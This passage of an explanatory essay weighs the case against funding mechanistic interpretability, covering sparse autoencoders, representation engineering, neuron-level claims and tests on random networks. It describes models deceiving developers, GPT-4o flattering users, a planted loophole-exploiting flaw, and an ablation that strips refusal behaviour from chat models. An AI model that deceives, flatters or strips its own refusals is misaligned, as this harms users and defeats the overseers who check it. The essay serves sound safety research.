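# The case that mechanistic interpretability does not repay its cost

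## What mechanistic interpretability promises, and what its sceptics deny

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and how they interact. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged companies, universities and governments to speed up this work. He hopes it will let people check whether an AI system is safe by looking inside it. A month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott (2025) called the returns on more than a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent" and recommended spending less on it.

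Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good, and the method the network ends up using is hard to read from those numbers. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering the finished network to recover algorithms and concepts that a person can understand.

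### Features, circuits and superposition

One of Amodei's examples is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A language model turns the words into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each containing many simple units called neurons. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

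A feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that the network represents in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that carry out a task. For the Dallas question, Amodei describes a circuit in which a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then activates "Austin". The word Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the circuit is evidence of an intermediate step that readers could only guess at from the text.

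Early work on image networks found some neurons that each stood for one feature, such as a car detector that responds when wheel detectors fire below it. In language models, however, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, so researchers cannot simply label each neuron with one feature. They explain this mix by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

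A layer with two neurons is enough to show the idea. Suppose the network needs three features there. It cannot give each one a neuron of its own, but it can give each one a direction in the plane formed by the two neurons' values:

- capital = (1, 0)
- Texas = (−0.6, 0.8)
- Dallas = (−0.6, −0.8)

Each of these arrows has length 1, and they point well away from one another. The first neuron's value falls by the same amount for Texas and Dallas, so someone who watches only that neuron cannot tell them apart, but the two neurons' values together identify the feature. This works well as long as few features are active together. When two are active, their arrows add up, and the sum can be hard to separate.

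### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool at the centre of the dispute is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One common version consists of two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc has one row for each dictionary entry and computes a score for each. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so z is a long list of almost all zeros. Each position in z is called a latent. Each column of the matrix W_dec holds the direction for one dictionary entry, and multiplying W_dec by z adds up the chosen directions to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² across many activations.

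For the two-neuron layer, suppose training has gone perfectly, so the dictionary holds exactly the three directions above. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, b is zero and k is 1. A text that activates only "Texas", with strength 2, gives x = 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). The score for "Texas" is (−0.6)(−1.2) + (0.8)(1.6) = 2. If "capital" is also active, with strength 1, the activations become (−0.2, 1.6).

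| | Texas alone | Texas and capital |
|---|---|---|
| Activations x | (−1.2, 1.6) | (−0.2, 1.6) |
| Score for capital | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Score for Texas | 2 | 1.4 |
| Score for Dallas | −0.56 | −1.16 |
| Latents z after TopK | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1.4, 0) |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (−1.2, 1.6) | (−0.84, 1.12) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.64 |

When only "Texas" is active, the SAE works as its designers hoped, turning two tangled numbers into one with an obvious meaning. When both features are active, it outputs a weaker "Texas" and loses "capital" altogether, although "capital" is what makes the answer Austin and not Houston. Raising k to 2 would not fix this by itself, because the Texas arrow points partly against "capital" and makes its score negative. Real SAEs have far larger dictionaries and allow more active entries, but they face the same trade-off between a short description and a complete one.

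Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries, and nothing in the equations concerns meaning. The labels come afterwards, when a person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent is active and writes a description. Researchers have to test separately whether the latent corresponds to a feature the network itself uses.

The method scales. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized commercial models, and used an AI system to help label them. He also suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found would be about 3 per cent of the total. Researchers can also use features to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model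 brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The safety bet

Amodei's case for interpretability begins with the risk that models deceive people. Developers cannot predict or rule out behaviour they did not intend, and asking a model about its intentions is of limited use if it might lie. He compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether they are one. Evidence from inside the model would not depend on its honesty. Amodei thinks such evidence is also the most likely way to prove that advanced models are dangerous, if they are, and that such proof might settle an argument that for now rests largely on theory.

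He also gives more everyday reasons. Developers can find jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, only by trying them out. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Some uses of models, such as mortgage decisions, legally require an explanation that nobody can currently give. Biologists could also learn from the patterns that models pick up in DNA and protein data.

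Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks and much else. Developers would scan a model, correct it through training and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. In a footnote, he adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan shows, because doing so would destroy the scan's value as an independent check.

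He bets "strongly" that the field will reach this goal within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In the same essay he expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the full scanner could easily arrive after the systems that most need scanning. That risk explains the urgency in the title and his calls for more researchers, more spending by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, disclosure rules for safety practices, and export controls on chips to China to gain a year or two.

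Amodei offers only thin evidence that any of this reduces risk, and he concedes "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". His main example is an exercise in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and Amodei gives no comparison showing how much the tools helped.

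Amodei does not claim that interpretability is the only safeguard. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to his essay, originally set out to refute the view that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but a later correction acknowledges that Amodei had not made so strong a claim.

### Three separate denials

People who reject this bet may be denying quite different things.

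Some sceptics hold that no method can completely reverse-engineer a large network. Past failures support this claim only weakly, because it covers every future technique. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that they should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. His reply gives a good reason to try, but a weaker reason to expect success. How much the impossibility claim matters depends on what one wants from the field. A partial account can be enough to find a fault, but it cannot show that a model is free of deception, since the deception might be in the part nobody has examined.

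Another position is that current methods produce convincing but false explanations. Researchers can already test this claim for each method, and a better method could make it obsolete next year. This failure also differs from a lack of understanding, because a field is safer when it knows how little it understands than when it wrongly believes it has understood.

The investment claim is that the returns from mechanistic interpretability do not justify the people, money and attention it now receives. According to a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first successes of 2023. Judging the claim requires assessing both the state of interpretability and what another researcher or dollar would achieve elsewhere.

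For that reason, the investment claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose an interpretability tool finds nine out of ten planted flaws and explains each correctly after six months of work by specialists, while another team finds the same nine in a week using only cleverly written prompts. The tool's explanations are accurate, and complete understanding may well be achievable in time, but a funder who wants flaws found should pay for the prompts. Conversely, partial and error-prone readings of a model would still be worth a great deal if they caught something that no other method could.

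Potts rejects the impossibility claim and lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models, but he says he has no success story to point to on safety. His example is the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts adds that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. So he grants much of what the investment claim needs and still wants the field to grow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems, also says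 that many of the practical benefits must wait for better methods. Much of the disagreement over funding is therefore about how long it is reasonable to wait for those benefits.

### The sceptics before 2025

The doubts predate the 2025 exchange. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named four research priorities: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around AI. It did not list interpretability as a priority, though it did call for tools to inspect models and for attempts to predict a model's capabilities from its weights. Hendrycks explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he and his colleagues had preferred specific transparency problems that were "more tractable and neglected" to a broad call for interpretability. This is an early form of the investment claim, and it does not depend on the field being hopeless.

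Peter S. Park's 2022 post "The limited upside of interpretability" was nearer to the impossibility claim. He argued that there is probably no shortcut for predicting what an advanced AI will do in a complex environment, so the only general way to find out is to run it. In the discussion that followed, he clarified that he expected useful progress to be "not zero", but too slow to solve alignment in the time available.

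The longest of these earlier critiques, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), touches on all three claims but rests mainly on opportunity cost. Segerie argued that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it, and that too many newcomers were choosing the subject. He pointed out that at the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. He still thought some people should work on it. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science before the breakthroughs come, but he agreed that junior researchers probably gave the subject too much weight.

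Hendrycks and Hiscott make all three claims and connect them. Segerie argued chiefly that people's time had better uses, but Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the field's disappointing record to its mistaken founding assumption that a system as complex as a modern AI model has a mechanism simple enough for a person to follow.

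## The argument from complexity, and the top-down alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott rest most of their case on the field's record, but they first give theoretical reasons to expect failure. Those reasons come to four premises:

1. AI models are complex systems, and scientists study complex systems through high-level regularities, as they do with the weather and the mind.
2. Nobody can compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. If somebody could, the model could have been far smaller.
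3. Compression drops the rare cases, which is often where the danger lies.
4. Researchers should therefore work top-down, starting from patterns across many neurons that track a high-level trait. Most mechanistic work goes bottom-up, from neurons and circuits.

### Weather, minds and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott use "complex system" to mean a system that has a huge number of components, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between them, and properties that appear only at scale. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists add up what each neuron contributes to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe a driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spaces and cannot say why, because too many unconscious influences affected the choice. They argue that if people cannot spell out their own reasoning, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step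 account of a model's reasoning.

The parking example is about self-report, but interpretability researchers do not rely on the network's descriptions of its own processing. They can record every activation, change one and run the same input again, which no psychologist can do with a driver.

A bigger problem is that the analogy does not settle which level of a network corresponds to the molecules. Weather forecasters ignore molecules, but they calculate with the pressure, temperature and wind in small boxes of air. Perhaps a single weight is like a molecule and a neuron is like one of those boxes. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances, where the same rules hold across many cases. The advice is good, but finding that level requires looking inside the network.

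Complex systems can also have simple faults. Sickle-cell disease affects the whole body, but biologists traced it to a change in one building block of one protein. Potts makes a similar point when he compares AI researchers who see no need for scientific theories to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. The complexity of AI models is a reason to try high-level descriptions early, but it does not show that we can learn nothing from studying lower levels.

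### A terabyte against a paragraph

A paragraph is roughly a kilobyte, so one that explained a terabyte of weights would have to be a billion times shorter than the weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if such a summary existed, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

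That is a strong argument against hoping to replace a model with a paragraph, but something that can be explained briefly cannot always be made small. One sentence can explain how to find a number in a telephone directory, but nobody can shrink the directory to a sentence, because most of it is names and numbers. If much of a language model's bulk is stored facts, it too may have a short explanation but be impossible to shrink to that length.

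Explaining one behaviour is also a much smaller job than explaining the model. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues gave a striking example in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations on harmful instructions, did the same for harmless instructions, and took the difference. This gave them a direction, r. They then removed that direction from the activations x throughout the network:

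x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ is the component of the activations x in that direction. The subtraction sets this component to zero and leaves the rest of x unchanged. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones.

In Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models in the study, the direction consists of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, compared with some 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. People can't understand the direction by reading its 4,096 numbers, but they can remember that the model refuses when its activations point far enough that way.

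Sceptics can fairly reply that this is a top-down result. Arditi and colleagues started from a behaviour and compared average activations, without needing to identify a neuron or a circuit. The direction they found also leaves much unexplained, such as how the model recognises a harmful request and why it misses some. But sceptics who make this reply accept that a behaviour of a very large model can have a short explanation. The difference in size between a terabyte model and a one-paragraph explanation is then an objection only to explaining the whole model at once.

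### What a short explanation leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity handles unusual inputs that no simple rule covers, and that an explanation which misses those inputs is of little use for safety. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that seeking explanations leads people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the rise in loss, the average error in predicting the next word, on a scale that made it look small. An autoencoder that captured only a tenth of a model's features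 might still raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit. His estimate concerns the autoencoders of 2024, but his warning about relying on averages applies to any method.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind accept part of the premise. They picture a network as an understandable main structure plus many messy, special-case rules that each help a little.

How much the tail matters depends on the kind of danger. A model that deceived its developers in many different situations would probably reuse some machinery across them, and that machinery might belong to the main structure. A jailbreak that depends on one odd string of characters could lie entirely in the tail, as could a backdoor that an attacker planted to trigger on a single phrase.

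Hendrycks and Hiscott's own alternative is also a compressed description of the model. A single direction for honesty is much shorter than a dictionary with millions of entries, and researchers usually find it by averaging over ordinary examples. If missing rare cases disqualifies a circuit, it should also disqualify the honesty direction.

### Representation engineering

Representation engineering is the top-down programme of finding and changing directions that represent high-level traits. Hendrycks has a stake in it because he co-authored the 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues that named it.

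In a typical experiment, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, for example by telling the model to answer honestly in one and dishonestly in the other. They record the activations for each pair and find the direction that best captures the differences. They can then measure how far new activations point along that direction, or add it to the activations to make the model behave more honestly. Hendrycks and Hiscott say such methods can make models more honest and more robust to adversarial attacks, edit their values, and make them unlearn knowledge that could help someone do harm. They also think Amodei's "MRI for AI" fits their approach better than his, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought neuron by neuron.

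Their "strong argument" for working at this level is that models often behave much the same after engineers remove entire layers. They infer that individual components offer far less insight than how those components are organised.

This argument reasons too loosely from the redundancy of a model's parts to the conclusion that studying them is uninformative. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so deleting one layer leaves most of the total in place. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, and engineers still learn a lot from studying engines. Redundancy makes experiments harder, since one part can compensate for another. But behaviour that stays "largely" the same may still change on unusual inputs, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the most important inputs for safety.

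Top-down research is also hard to separate from bottom-up research. Researchers in both record activations and look for directions in them. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, co-authored the refusal paper, which could equally count as representation engineering. Researchers also steer models with sparse autoencoder latents in the same way.

Even a neuron has a direction, the fixed list of numbers that it scales and adds to the running total when it is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) found that these directions steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

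A researcher working top-down has to choose a trait and find examples of it before starting, which is a good way to look for a danger people already have in mind. One working bottom-up lists the model's parts first and labels them later, and so may find something nobody thought to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In their tests of unlearning, most methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. These results are a reason to keep some people working bottom-up, even if most safety projects should start top-down.

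### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the picture of neural networks as tangled, announced on 15 October 2026 that he had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that people can now understand most neurons in modern models. If he is right, the complexity premise is about the wrong level, and neurons are themselves the kind of regularity that scientists look for.

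Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and stands to gain from optimism about the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

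One of his examples is a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. It responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers took this mix as evidence of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Such redescriptions are easy to come up with after the fact, since almost any two objects have something in common. This one can at least be tested, because if it is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in things that are neither cats nor cars.

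His retraining experiments are better evidence. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He added ordinary architectural improvements from later years, kept the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind. If superposition were the reason neurons are hard to interpret, those in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

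The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and he now estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

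Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how he treats weak activations and on what he counts as one job. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" also came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He sees this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might see two jobs.

His colleagues have since published more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Curt Tigges, Matthew Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those experts, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also gave a second model written descriptions of neurons and had it predict which passages would activate them. It was right 95 per cent of the time, but it only had to tell those passages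 from random text, which is a fairly easy test. They concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel, and it added "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

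### Readable neurons and an unreadable network

The critics mainly doubt that being able to read individual neurons amounts to understanding the network. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no significant change to the big picture. He argued that approximating what each neuron does is different from understanding how the whole network works, according to 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026).

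Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right, just as a list of job titles can cover nearly everyone in a large company and still explain almost none of its decisions. Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The number of neurons at work is itself a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent, the figure from Goodfire's paper. Among models that use all their neurons on every token, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

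If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word label, the labels for a single token would run to nearly three million words. An account of one answer might need far fewer neurons. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about compression still holds for the model as a whole, even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron.

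Their worry about rare cases also applies. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and proposes trying its methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A simple test would be whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. A small rise in average loss would not show this, because the average could barely move even if the model failed on most of these unusual inputs.

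## Convincing explanations that fail a check: tests on random networks

A convincing label for a neuron or a latent can be wrong. Researchers can test the method that produced it by running the same method on a randomised network, in which they have replaced the learned weights with random numbers. If the method explains this network, which has learned nothing, as convincingly as it explains the trained one, then its convincing explanations are not evidence of learning.

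When a method fails this check, some of its explanations of the trained network may still be true, but people cannot tell which ones by how convincing they look.

### Earlier failures

Hendrycks and Hiscott list several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They begin with feature visualisation, which Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced in 2015 to discover what activates individual neurons in image classifiers. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers, but many of the pictures looked too strange to match any human concept unless researchers selected the clearest ones. This is a weak example of a misleading method, because people are not convinced by pictures they cannot interpret.

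Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, and the highlighted parts often look sensible to people. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) set layers of image networks to random values and found that some kinds of map, including those made by guided backpropagation, barely changed. But saliency maps point to parts of the input rather than parts of the network, so these failures are only indirect evidence against mechanistic interpretability.

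The third case concerns a single neuron in BERT, an early language model. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that activated it most strongly and found a clear pattern. When they repeated the search on a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. This test changed the data and left the weights alone, but the lesson is similar, because the researchers had mistaken a property of their first dataset for a property of the neuron.

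### Scoring explanations automatically

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use language models to write and test the labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its software could describe 1.5 million latents from the small model GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The test produces an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a description predicts where a latent is active. In a version called fuzzing, a language model first reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. It is then given passages in which special characters mark certain tokens. Using only the description, it judges in which passages the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

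Researchers summarise its answers with the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose it gives two correct passages ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2. The correct passage has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect passage, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

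### The same scores without any learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what a network has learned. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their experiment compared five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
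- **Step 0:** the same model before any training.
- **Fully re-randomised:** the researchers redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised except for embeddings:** the same procedure, but the model kept its learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens where they enter the network.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with a fresh random list of numbers each time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

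The researchers trained TopK SAEs at various layers of each version on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once. They sampled 100 latents per SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write and test a description of each.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. In those with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell in later layers for the trained and randomised versions alike. This decline disappeared at 1 billion parameters. Larger models had higher scores in every version except the control.

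The control kept all the trained weights but used inconsistent tokens, and the language model could describe the resulting latents barely better than by guessing. The language model could describe latents well when they came from random weights with consistent tokens. In this experiment, a high score depended on regularities in the input and did not require learned weights.

Heap and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some tests with ten times as much training text and with different dictionary sizes. They also trained a deliberately poor SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as activations and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its auto-interpretability scores were about as good.

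### Single tokens and abstract features

In one re-randomised model, the strongest examples for a latent were "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, which share only the letters "lat". Another latent was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model wrongly described it as representing people or bodies with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept.

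Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation in its strongest examples that falls on token i. If the latent is active only on "Stark", that token has a share of 1, and H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the activation spreads equally over eight different tokens, each has a share of 1/8, and H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

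In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represented more abstract features. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise. High entropy alone does not establish that latents are abstract, since the control had high entropy throughout and its latents made no sense. The trained model differed because some of its latents were active on many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions.

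Other evidence fits this account. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million SAE features in five models, found that features for single words were concentrated in the first layer. In a 2025 online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that such features are the easiest to describe, because "active on this token" is a complete hypothesis. Another blamed the evaluation methods and bet that SAE features from random networks would be much worse than those from real ones.

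The commenters also recalled that Anthropic had tried random weights in its first SAE paper, in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token latents in a one-layer model but could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues cite this result and another from chess models, where researchers can compare a latent with a known fact, such as whether there is a knight on f3. In both cases SAEs did better on trained networks.

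Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found features the network learned to compute. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The paper's original title, "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", suggested a broader claim, and the later title is about metrics. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not discuss the experiment, although it first appeared in January 2025, four months before their essay, and supports their case better than feature visualisation does.

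### Why random networks contain structure

It may seem odd that an SAE can find anything at all in a random network. One reason is that random weights can preserve structure that is already in the input. Suppose the input x is in superposition, so that x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives

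Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The strengths z stay the same, and only the directions change. In the earlier two-neuron example, "capital", "Texas" and "Dallas" had the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). An arbitrary matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) turns them into (2, 1), (−0.4, −1.4) and (−2, 0.2). The matrix was not trained on geography, but the three features still have different directions that an SAE could find.

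Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so this equation is only part of the explanation. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the outputs still looked superposed, sometimes more so than the inputs. Even structureless random inputs gave outputs that an SAE could reconstruct from few entries. Random networks may therefore preserve sparse structure and also create some of it. The researchers do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

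### Randomising the autoencoder

A second experiment used a fully trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations. They built these from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

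When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they reproduced about two-thirds of the variance in the activations. One found 3 features out of 3,200. In a second test, some features were much more common than others, as in real models. The SAEs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the other designs found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all of these were the most common ones. This directly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that compressed explanations lose rare cases, at least in artificial data whose features occur independently.

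For the tests on real activations, the researchers built three restricted SAEs. In the first, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values. In the second, they did the same to the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In the third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which means an angle of at most about 37 degrees.

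The table gives results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The second row shows how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a language, where 0.5 is chance. For the third row, the researchers copied latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit would make the model give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there.

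| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE with near-random directions also scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones, so good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

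"Match" is too strong a word for much of this. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The SAE with randomly fixed directions scored 0.55, much closer to doing nothing than to the trained SAE's 0.72. Across all the layers and models in the researchers' significance tests, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at identifying concepts in 21 and at editing in 20.

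The near-random SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a large similarity in this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot. Its good results show that large random components in the dictionary barely lower scores on standard tests, but not that training was useless. The results for identifying concepts are more worrying, since even fully random directions came close to the trained SAE. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance.

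Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design should first show that it clearly beats the handicapped versions.

### The dead salmon

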